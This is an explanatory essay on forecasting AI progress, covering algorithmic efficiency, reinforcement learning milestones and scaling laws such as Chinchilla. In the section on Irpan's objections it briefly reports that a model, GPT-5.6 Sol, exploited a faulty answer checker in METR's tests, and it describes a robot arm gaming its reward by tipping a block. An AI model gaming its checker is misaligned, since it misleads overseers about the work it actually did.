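Forecasters can measure the combined effect of research advances instead of adding up the gains reported in separate papers. One such measure is algorithmic efficiency, which is how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance as an older one. If the old method takes 10²² operations to reach a certain error and the new one takes 10²¹, the efficiency gain is tenfold.

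Effective compute combines this gain with the growth of hardware budgets:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁴ operations. A year later it trains another with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, using new methods that need a third as much compute for the same performance. The new model's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁴ × 3, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, so it should perform about as well as one trained with the old methods and twelve times the original compute. On a logarithmic scale, 56% of the increase comes from physical compute and 44% from better methods.

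These rates are close to common estimates. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. Forethought assumes that half of recent progress came from more compute and half from better software, which implies growth of about 3.2-fold a year from each. The paper is openly speculative. Its definition of "software" includes training data and techniques for using a finished model, as well as algorithms.

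### Why the yearly estimates differ

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others, gives the best-known estimate for language models, based on hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, or roughly 22,000 over the whole period.

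In later work on the shared benchmark scale, Ho and colleagues estimated efficiency from ability on many benchmarks. Their estimates were higher than earlier ones, though they considered the two sets broadly consistent. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions or solve problems, so scores can rise without any improvement in pre-training.

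The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The post estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, including gains from post-training. A result that took 10²⁴ operations would take about 3.6 × 10²³ a year later at the 2024 study's rate, but 1.7 to 6.3 × 10²² at MIRI's.

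Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Later developers know that the result is possible, and they can train on a stronger model's answers, as OpenThinker's developers did. The company with the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from. MIRI's rate is therefore useful for predicting when smaller developers will match today's best models, but multiplying a leading company's compute by 60 each year would greatly overstate its progress.

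In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a critic argued that the figure is too high even for catch-up progress. Newer models may benefit more from contamination and from tuning to the tests. They are also more likely to reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use. The author replied that reasoning is a real algorithmic advance. That is fair when estimating the computation needed for training, but an estimate of the computation needed to run the model must include the extra reasoning.

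Even estimates of the same quantity are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate nearly tenfold. It also suggests that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

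For comparison, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* cites an estimate that progress in image recognition is 0.4 orders of magnitude, or 2.5-fold, a year, with an 80% interval from about 1.8- to 6-fold. A forecaster could defend a figure near either end of that interval, but over five years the low end implies a gain of about 17-fold and the high end about 7,500-fold.

### Gains that depend on scale

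The formula for effective compute is simplest when an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that the proportion saved by the largest improvements varies with scale. They tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain from known innovations.

The researchers first changed one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed error. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. They also compared the modern Transformer with its common predecessor in language research, the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold. Published estimates for other innovations, including better data, brought the total to about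 76-fold, leaving a gap of about 290-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. In both cases the error fell as a power of compute, but the Transformer's fell faster. With *E* for the error that no amount of compute removes and *C* for compute, the two curves are:

LSTM error = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*a*)

Transformer error = *E* + *B* × *C*^(−*b*)

Here *b* is larger than *a*. Setting the errors equal shows how much compute the Transformer saves:

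efficiency gain = constant × *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*)

If *a* is 0.06 and *b* is 0.09, the gain grows as the cube root of compute. A Transformer that saves a factor of 5 in compute at 10¹⁶ operations would then save a factor of 50 at 10¹⁹ and 500 at 10²², with no change to the architecture.

In the experiments, the saving rose from 7.9-fold at a high error to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating to typical 2017 compute budgets gives a saving of about 77-fold. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a similar but lower range of 10- to 50-fold at large scale, and notes that some other innovations help little or even do harm in small models.

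Another gain that grew with scale came from dividing compute differently between model size and training text. Researchers had followed a 2020 rule that favoured larger models, until DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that both should grow equally. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, the level that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, their estimate has three parts:

| Source | Efficiency gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
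|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes with the same gain at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Together these give a total gain of roughly 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The 2024 estimate of the total is 6.5 times as large, and the difference may come from better data, smaller innovations or errors in the extrapolation. At 10¹⁶ operations, the same innovations might have produced only a 20-fold gain over the decade, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from hardware.

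The yearly rate also depends on the system chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues examine mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. As compute budgets grow, the advantage of these models over an LSTM rises by 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold, so the second comparison shows no yearly progress.

This matters for forecasts that treat hardware and algorithms as independent. With the exponents in the example, compute that grows 4.1-fold a year raises the measured efficiency gain 1.6-fold a year without any new invention. If compute growth slows to twofold a year, the efficiency gain rises only 1.26-fold a year. A forecaster who lowers compute growth but keeps the old rate of algorithmic progress will overestimate future progress.

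### How strong is the case for scale?

The main weakness is the extrapolation from small models to 10²² operations. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the exponents becomes a large error at that scale. The two scale-dependent gains still made up most of the total when the gap between the exponents was made 25% larger or smaller, but the exact multiples are much less certain.

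The LSTM baseline may also be poorly tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings might make the LSTM more competitive and reduce the largest gain in the table. As a precedent, they cite SGD, an older optimiser that experts long considered unsuitable for Transformers until another group nearly closed the gap with the right settings.

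They also ran no experiments on data, which Epoch AI suspects is the main source of progress. In one large comparison, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, but the developers who ran it claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. If better data has mattered more than that range suggests, the Transformer's estimated share of the total is too high.

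The advantage of the new optimisers shrank in larger models, so gains do not always grow with scale either. The failures Zhao and colleagues reported are harder to interpret. HyperConnections, which adds extra paths between layers, lowered the score of their 1.2-billion-parameter model by 2 points, but its inventors had reported benefits in a 671-billion-parameter model. The method may help only very large models, or it may not transfer at all. Zhao and colleagues also used a simplified version of it, so their test cannot show which explanation is right.

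A gain measured by prediction error can also fail to improve the abilities that a forecaster cares about. One change to attention raised the error by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points. Gundlach and colleagues measured only prediction error, and their analysis, which ends in 2023, omits reasoning models. By another estimate, reasoning improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, but makes each use much more expensive.

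### What can a forecaster learn from a year's papers?

A count of papers shows where researchers are working and how many new methods a developer could try, but not the rate of progress. Suppose twenty papers in a year each report a 1.2-fold efficiency gain. Multiplied together, the gains come to 38-fold. If only four of the methods work in the developer's own system, the product falls to 2.1-fold. If those four overlap as much as the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues combined, the total is about 1.6-fold.

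Nobody knows in advance which four will work, and the assumption of equal gains is unrealistic. Counting papers gives the one that introduced the Transformer the same weight as one on a change that every developer later ignored. Reading the papers helps, but their small experiments may not show which method will matter most at larger scale.

A better record would compare each year's strongest combined system with the same older system on a fixed test, and report the gain at two or more levels of compute. Armstrong and colleagues proposed regular comparisons of this kind for text retrieval and described a public database for them. The most useful evidence for a new method is a gain that another group has reproduced over a well-tuned baseline that already includes the other recent improvements.

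## What has progress in reinforcement learning predicted?

Past progress in reinforcement learning has been a fairly good guide to later progress on tasks that a program can easily practise many times and a computer can score. These include Go, Atari games, StarCraft, and the mathematics and programming problems on which companies now train language models. Past progress has been a poor guide to progress on other tasks and to when a large laboratory would take up a problem.

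### The learning loop, and why games came first

A reinforcement learning program follows a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. After each batch of play, the training procedure makes the actions that earned more reward more likely, then repeats the process with the new policy. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* compares this to learning a board game from a friend who explains only which moves are valid, so the learner has to work out the goal by losing thousands of games.

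Games suit reinforcement learning because programs can collect experience from them quickly. A laboratory that runs 1,000 copies of a game at normal speed collects almost three years of play in a day, while a single robot collects one day's worth. The win or score also serves as the reward, so nobody has to design one. In competitive games, a program can play against copies of itself, so its opponent improves at the same pace.

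In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018), Alex Irpan, who was then working on robotics at Google, listed these among the features that the field's successes shared. He added that researchers had often simplified the problem first. One program played the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee at a superhuman level, but only with one character on one stage.

### AlphaGo and the trend in Go

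In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, by five games to none. It combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, and it had learned first from human games and then from playing itself. Press reports described the win as about a decade early, in line with a forecast by Rémi Coulom, who designed the earlier program Crazy Stone. In March 2016, the day before AlphaGo played the much stronger Lee Sedol, Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that a careful forecaster should have been less surprised by the win over Fan Hui.

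In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted that they would overtake the best humans in four years. Brundage counted this as one year off. Some of that accuracy was probably luck, because progress slowed after 2011 and repeating the calculation in early 2015 would probably have given a later date. Brundage doubted it would have been as much as ten years later.

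Most of AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs may have come from hardware. The smallest version in DeepMind's tests ran on 48 CPUs and one GPU, and was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. It had an Elo rating of about 2,200, while the largest version, with 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, was rated well over 3,000. An 800-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about 99% of games. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, compared with one or two on Facebook's Go program. The earlier trend was based on small teams with modest computers, so forecasters could not use it to predict when a large company would make a serious attempt.

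Brundage then made his own extrapolation. He fitted a line to AlphaGo's rating against its number of graphics processors and extended it from two seconds of computation per move to the equivalent of about five minutes. The line reached a rating of roughly 3,500, about Lee's level. AlphaGo won the match 4–1. But DeepMind had improved the program since October, so the result doesn't show how strong extra computation alone would have made it.

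He also wrote in advance that his opinion of these methods would rise if a program reached similar strength through self-play alone, which AlphaGo Zero did in 2017.

### Atari and StarCraft

In the 2016 survey, machine learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. The median estimates were a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. In spring 2020, DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in the usual benchmark.

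Whether this result resolved the question depended on the question's wording. In *Atari early*, Grace (2020) pointed out that there are hundreds of Atari games, not 57. But the benchmark's designers had drawn 50 of the 57 at random from 123 eligible titles, so success on these suggests success on the rest. The survey also counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, whether or not anyone had. The human standard, however, came from a DeepMind tester who had practised each game for about two hours, and Grace easily found higher scores online. She concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible, and suggested waiting a few weeks in case someone found a problem with the result.

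The milestone therefore probably came before the date by which the researchers had given it a 10% chance of happening. This is weak evidence that they were too cautious, because only 19 people answered that version of the question. Even if the group had been perfectly calibrated, AI would have achieved about three of the survey's 32 tasks by their 10% dates.

StarCraft is harder than Atari in some respects, because players act continuously and cannot see most of what their opponent is doing. In early 2017, Brundage gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional player by the end of 2018. A year later, he reported that the question was still open and that he had made a bet on it. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 on 19 December 2018, less than two weeks before the deadline, but DeepMind did not announce the result until January. Komincz then won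 a live rematch against a version that had to move its view around the map as a human player does.

The forecast came true as worded, but a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whether or not it comes true, so this one is almost no evidence of Brundage's skill. The annual StarCraft competition for programs would have been a misleading guide, since none of the top three entries in 2017 used deep learning. As with Go, the jump came from a large laboratory outside the existing series of results. The survey also included a StarCraft question, which Grace still described in April 2020 as close but not exactly resolved.

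### Irpan's objections

Irpan wrote his critique between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar, when enthusiasm was high. He said that when people asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought he was right at least 70% of the time.

His first complaint was the amount of experience required. Rainbow, the combined Atari program, needed about 18 million frames to reach a median of 100%, or 83 hours of play on games that most people pick up in minutes. The previous record was 70 million frames. A simulated body that learned to run over obstacles needed 64 parallel workers for more than 100 hours. These requirements rule the method out for tasks where a computer can't easily generate experience.

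Rewards were also difficult to specify. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to lift a red block and stack it on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to raise that face by tipping the block over. Rewarding only the finished stack would avoid this, but then the program would have no reward to learn from unless it first stacked a block by accident.

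The third problem was instability. Three of Irpan's ten runs on a simple pendulum-balancing task failed, although the runs differed only in their random seed. He had expected to reproduce one published algorithm in two or three weeks, but it took six, partly because he could not easily tell a programming error from bad luck.

About two years later, Tessler argued in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of these problems. Some new methods needed less experience, some could learn from recorded data, and others learned a reward from people's preferences. But these were separate advances, so a program that uses one doesn't automatically gain the others.

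Language models got around the first objection more completely, in a way Irpan had anticipated. He suggested using reinforcement learning only as a final step, after a faster method had taught the program the basics. After pre-training, a language model can already solve some problems, so it earns rewards immediately. The reward is easier to define when a computer can check the answers, but models can still exploit a faulty checker, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Instability remains a problem for developers.

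Irpan also revised his broader forecasts. In August 2020, he gave a 10% chance that AI would match people at 95% of economically valuable work by 2035, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2070. Those dates were already a revision, and a LessWrong summary, *My AI timelines have sped up*, lists better tools and computing among the reasons. In January 2024, Irpan (2024) moved the 10% date from 2035 to 2028 and raised the chance by 2035 to 25%, but kept the 50% and 90% dates the same. These forecasts concern AI in general, so they don't show how much his view of reinforcement learning itself had changed.

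### Training language models on checkable answers

In 2024, OpenAI showed with o1 that large-scale reinforcement learning could greatly improve a language model's ability to reason through long problems. OpenAI did not publish the training method, but DeepSeek gave the first full account of a comparable one with its R1 model in 2025.

The loop is the same as in games. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes, for example, 16 solutions. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used, then compares each solution with the others:

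advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

In a review of the year quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls this the major new stage of training in 2025. It also affected forecasts far beyond mathematics. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, o1 and its successor o3 led many people to expect human-level AI much sooner. Scepticism returned during 2025, but in early 2026 many experts began to predict that AI would soon improve itself rapidly. These large swings within eighteen months suggest that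 forecasters were reacting strongly to a few recent models.

### Can small runs predict a larger one?

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. They fitted a sigmoid to the model's pass rate, the share of attempts that give the correct answer:

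*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

Here *R* is the pass rate after *C* GPU-hours of training, *R*₀ is the starting pass rate, and *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. This is the logistic curve from earlier sections with the logarithm of compute in place of the date.

Suppose *R*₀ is 30%, *A* is 65%, *B* is 1.7 and *C*ₘ is 10,000 hours. The pass rate is then 47.5% after 10,000 hours, 62.9% after 50,000 and 64.3% after 100,000, so the second 50,000 hours add only 1.4 points.

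For the main test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A sigmoid fitted to the first 50,000 hours, leaving out the earliest 1,500, predicted a performance ceiling of 64.5%. The full run levelled off near 65%. A power law, the usual curve for pre-training, predicted a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same data. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the power law's estimate to 74% but did not change the sigmoid's. Three runs of a smaller experiment suggested a margin of error of about two points. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 hours also closely predicted the results up to 45,000.

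These are good predictions, but they extend only two to three times beyond the fitted data, and scores near the curve's ceiling can't change much. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues also chose their training recipe partly for its stability. Their baseline recipe broke down after about 3,500 hours, and no smooth curve would have predicted its later scores.

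The ceiling depends on the recipe and the model. In one comparison, doing the network's final calculation with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Undoing that change in the finished recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, so its gain overlapped with those from other changes, much as in Rainbow. The larger model overtook the smaller one using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. A forecaster can therefore use the curve to predict how a run will continue, but not how good the next recipe will be.

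*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) compared the sigmoid with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, in which each doubling adds the same number of points. Both were fitted to the first 200 steps of training, which then continued to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Over the first 200 steps the two curves were often almost indistinguishable, with an average R² above 0.99. After that, a model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. A very close fit to the early steps therefore did not show whether progress would level off later in the run.

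### New abilities or more reliable ones?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning used lines of reasoning the base model could already produce, which challenged the common belief that this training teaches models new ways to reason. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add new reasoning patterns.

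Much of the dispute concerns a measure called Pass@*N*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *N* attempts. If the chance of success on a problem is *p* per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. An invented test with two problems shows how training can raise Pass@1 and lower Pass@1024:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt, problem 1 | 30% | 80% |
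| Chance per attempt, problem 2 | 1% | 0% |
| Pass@1 | 15.5% | 40% |
| Pass@1024 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

The trained model is more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model solves more problems if someone can check a thousand answers to each.

Others have reported the opposite result. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a small model for 16,000 GPU-hours and found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training on a planned sequence of problems can also give a model abilities its base model lacks. That is plausible, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it always fails, and practice on easier problems might produce its first success.

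Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually raised Pass@1 and lowered Pass@1024 on mathematics tests. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved, both rose, Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. They also compared the strategies in each model's 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, compared with 3.24 for the base model), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

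A strategy missing from 16 of the base model's answers is not necessarily new, because a strategy the model uses 2% of the time would be absent from all 16 in 72% of cases. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can raise or lower Pass@1024 without adding new strategies.

Pass@1024 can reward lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but some of the base models' apparent range on this test may be luck. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which grading the reasoning as well as the answer changed the comparison.

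The evidence favours the view that current reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, with exceptions on problems the base model seldom solves. Whether training adds an ability or makes one more reliable matters less for forecasting, because a model whose chance of solving a problem rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 has, in practice, gained a new ability. The problems a base model occasionally solves may therefore be an early sign of what training can soon make routine.

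### How long can the compute keep growing?

Reinforcement learning compute grew quickly at first because it started small. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning on R1-Zero, an early version of R1, which was 3.75% of the compute for pre-training. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

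Starting from DeepSeek's share, a 27-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute would match pre-training compute, and two tenfold increases would go well past it. After this point, a company can expand reinforcement learning only about as fast as its total compute, unless it cuts something else. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, slowing from tenfold to fourfold growth a year reduces the yearly gain by 40%. Companies do not publish their current shares, so outsiders can't say how close the leading laboratories are to this limit.

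In a particularly pessimistic estimate, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that a gain comparable to one GPT generation would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. Khatri's results suggest that better recipes and larger base models could reduce that figure. There is also some evidence of continued returns. Cheng and colleagues note that Meta reported in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model gained steadily with each doubling of training steps. However, Meta measured these gains on training scores, which do not necessarily rise in step with ability on new problems.

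### Tasks without checkable answers

Cheng and colleagues trained two models, from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but their scores on many other tests moved in opposite directions. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but not all of its other scores. The fitted curves also predicted later scores less accurately on programming and planning tests than on mathematics. Improvement in mathematics alone is therefore a weak basis for predicting a model's progress in other areas.

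These tests still have scoring rules, so they are only indirect evidence about work that no program can score. In METR's November results, models designed evaluations that METR's staff judged useless. This evidence is more direct but covers few tasks.

Dwarkesh (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, takes companies' spending on training as a sign of limited transfer. An industry now builds practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. He argues that there would be little point in training each skill beforehand if models could soon learn such skills on the job. But companies might still pay for the environments because they want the skills now, so the spending is weak evidence about what models will be able to learn in a few years.

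Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will complete half of fairly difficult software tasks that would take people years or even decades, provided the results are easy and cheap to check and the work needs few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicts that the limit will be tasks that would take people hours or days.

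## What has progress in generative models predicted?

Progress in generative models has been a good guide to the average error a larger language model will make in predicting text, but a much poorer guide to which tasks that model will be able to do. In image generation, people who expected particular failures to disappear were right, although several expected this to happen sooner than it did.

### What a generative model learns

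A generative model uses training examples to learn which texts, images or sounds are likely. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one.

Because these probabilities are explicit, researchers can score the model on text it was not trained on. The usual score is the loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave 50% and 5% to two successive tokens, its loss over them is (0.69 + 3.00)/2, or about 1.84. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero, because the preceding text does not always determine the next token.

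Scaling laws have been most useful for text, because the training errors of image models don't reliably track image quality. The image-making half of a generative adversarial network turns random numbers into images, but it doesn't give the probability of an image. Its training error depends on how good the opposing network is, so the errors of two such models aren't comparable. A diffusion model, the type behind most image generators of the early 2020s, learns by predicting the random noise added to real images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually guided by a text prompt. Developers can measure how well it predicts the noise, but this is only loosely related to how good the images look.

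### From learning curves to scaling laws

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error falls as training data grows. Working at the Chinese company Baidu, they trained models on successively larger portions of the same dataset, each about twice the size of the last, and looked for the best model for each portion. They did this for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four, the error followed a power law over a wide range:

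error = *a* × *m*^*β*

Here *m* is the number of training examples, *a* is a constant, and *β* sets how fast the error falls. Earlier theory had mostly predicted a *β* of −0.5 or −1, but the measured values were usually between −0.07 and −0.35. A forecast of costs depends heavily on *β*, because halving the error takes about 7 times as much data at −0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at −0.07.

The power law has limits at both ends. With too little data a model does little better than guessing, and with enough data the error approaches a floor. Between these limits, a forecaster can also use the power law to estimate how much data a target error rate would require, as *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) did. The estimates were highest for language, where the exponents were closest to zero.

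Hestness and colleagues found that better network designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. This does not seem to hold for every design, since Gundlach and colleagues later found that the Transformer's error fell faster with compute than the LSTM's. The statistical evidence for power laws was also weaker than the straight lines on the charts made it look. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, called power laws no more than a good candidate, because most studies had neither formally tested the fit nor compared it with other curves.

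Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to model size and compute in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that only represent the vocabulary. Each doubling of the parameter count lowered the loss by about 5%, given enough data. Ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11% when it was allocated optimally.

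These formulas have no floor, so they imply a loss of zero with unlimited resources, which Kaplan and colleagues recognised was impossible. They estimated where the trend had to break, which few forecasts do so specifically. At roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, their formula for compute predicted a lower loss than their formula for data allowed. The estimate was uncertain by about a factor of ten in either direction.

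### The wrong division of compute

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues proposed a rule that favoured larger models. Their formula implies that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers followed this advice for two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

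In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute means roughly 3.2 times as much of each. They based this on more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. A loss measured partway through a long schedule is higher than the same model would reach on a schedule designed to end there, so Kaplan's method made training on less text look worse than it was. Kaplan's team also relied on smaller models.

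To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and had already passed the 63.4% that 73 forecasters had predicted on average for June 2023. A forecaster who knew only how much compute developers would use would have missed this gain, because it came from using the same amount differently. Chinchilla also used a better optimiser and a slightly different mixture of text, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of model size.

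### Extrapolating the loss

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula that includes a floor:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*L* is the predicted loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. *A*/*N*^*α* is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and *B*/*D*^*β* is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the results of training runs.

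The constants Hoffmann's team published were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in one of the original paper's charts and refitted the formula. The original fit had stopped too early because Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. The published exponents were also rounded, which alone changed the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The original constants implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected constants gave about 20, the ratio that Chinchilla had used and that the team's two other methods supported.

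With the corrected constants, the formula is:

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

The table applies it to Gopher, Chinchilla, and an imaginary model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its training text. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the imaginary model would need 100 times as much compute as Chinchilla.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Predicted loss |
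|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 100 times Chinchilla's compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from training on too little text, which is why a smaller model trained on more text could beat it. A hypothetical model with 100 times Chinchilla's compute would have 56% less avoidable loss than Chinchilla but only 4.4% less total loss, because most of the total is unavoidable.

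The original constants, taken at full precision, give a loss of 1.921 for Chinchilla and 1.806 for the imaginary model. The two versions of the formula differ by 0.08 on the large model's loss, almost as much as the improvement the corrected formula predicts from the extra compute. The predicted improvements are closer, at 0.088 with the corrected formula and 0.115 with the original. Neither fit included a model with more than 16 billion parameters, so 700 billion is a long extrapolation. The losses also apply only to DeepMind's text and its way of dividing text into tokens, so a forecaster can't compare them directly with another company's.

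The original paper also greatly overstated its precision, giving an interval only 0.001 wide for the exponent that determines how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 points from the paper by another method and obtained an interval about 0.045 wide, centred on 0.50. The main recommendation, to increase model size and training text together, therefore still holds.

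The recommendation considers only training, and developers often have reasons to ignore it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter. Under the corrected formula, such a model takes about a fifth more training compute than Chinchilla and has a higher loss, 2.02. But it needs only about a ninth as much computation to produce each token, which can easily justify the extra training compute and higher loss if millions of people use it. A forecast of training compute is therefore not enough to predict how large the next models will be.

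### Why predictable loss does not give predictable abilities

Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide what look like sudden changes in ability. One reason is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.1 as it learns arithmetic. Its overall loss falls by only 0.003, about a ninth of the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla, so nobody could tell from the average when the model had learned to add.

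Chinchilla's results were similarly uneven. Its average MMLU score was 7.6 points higher than Gopher's, and it improved on 51 of the 57 subjects, but it did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. The formula gives a single loss for each model, so it could not have predicted which subjects would get worse.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. On some tasks, including arithmetic, models scored near zero or chance across a wide range of sizes, then much higher above a certain size. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have predicted that the larger models would fail too.

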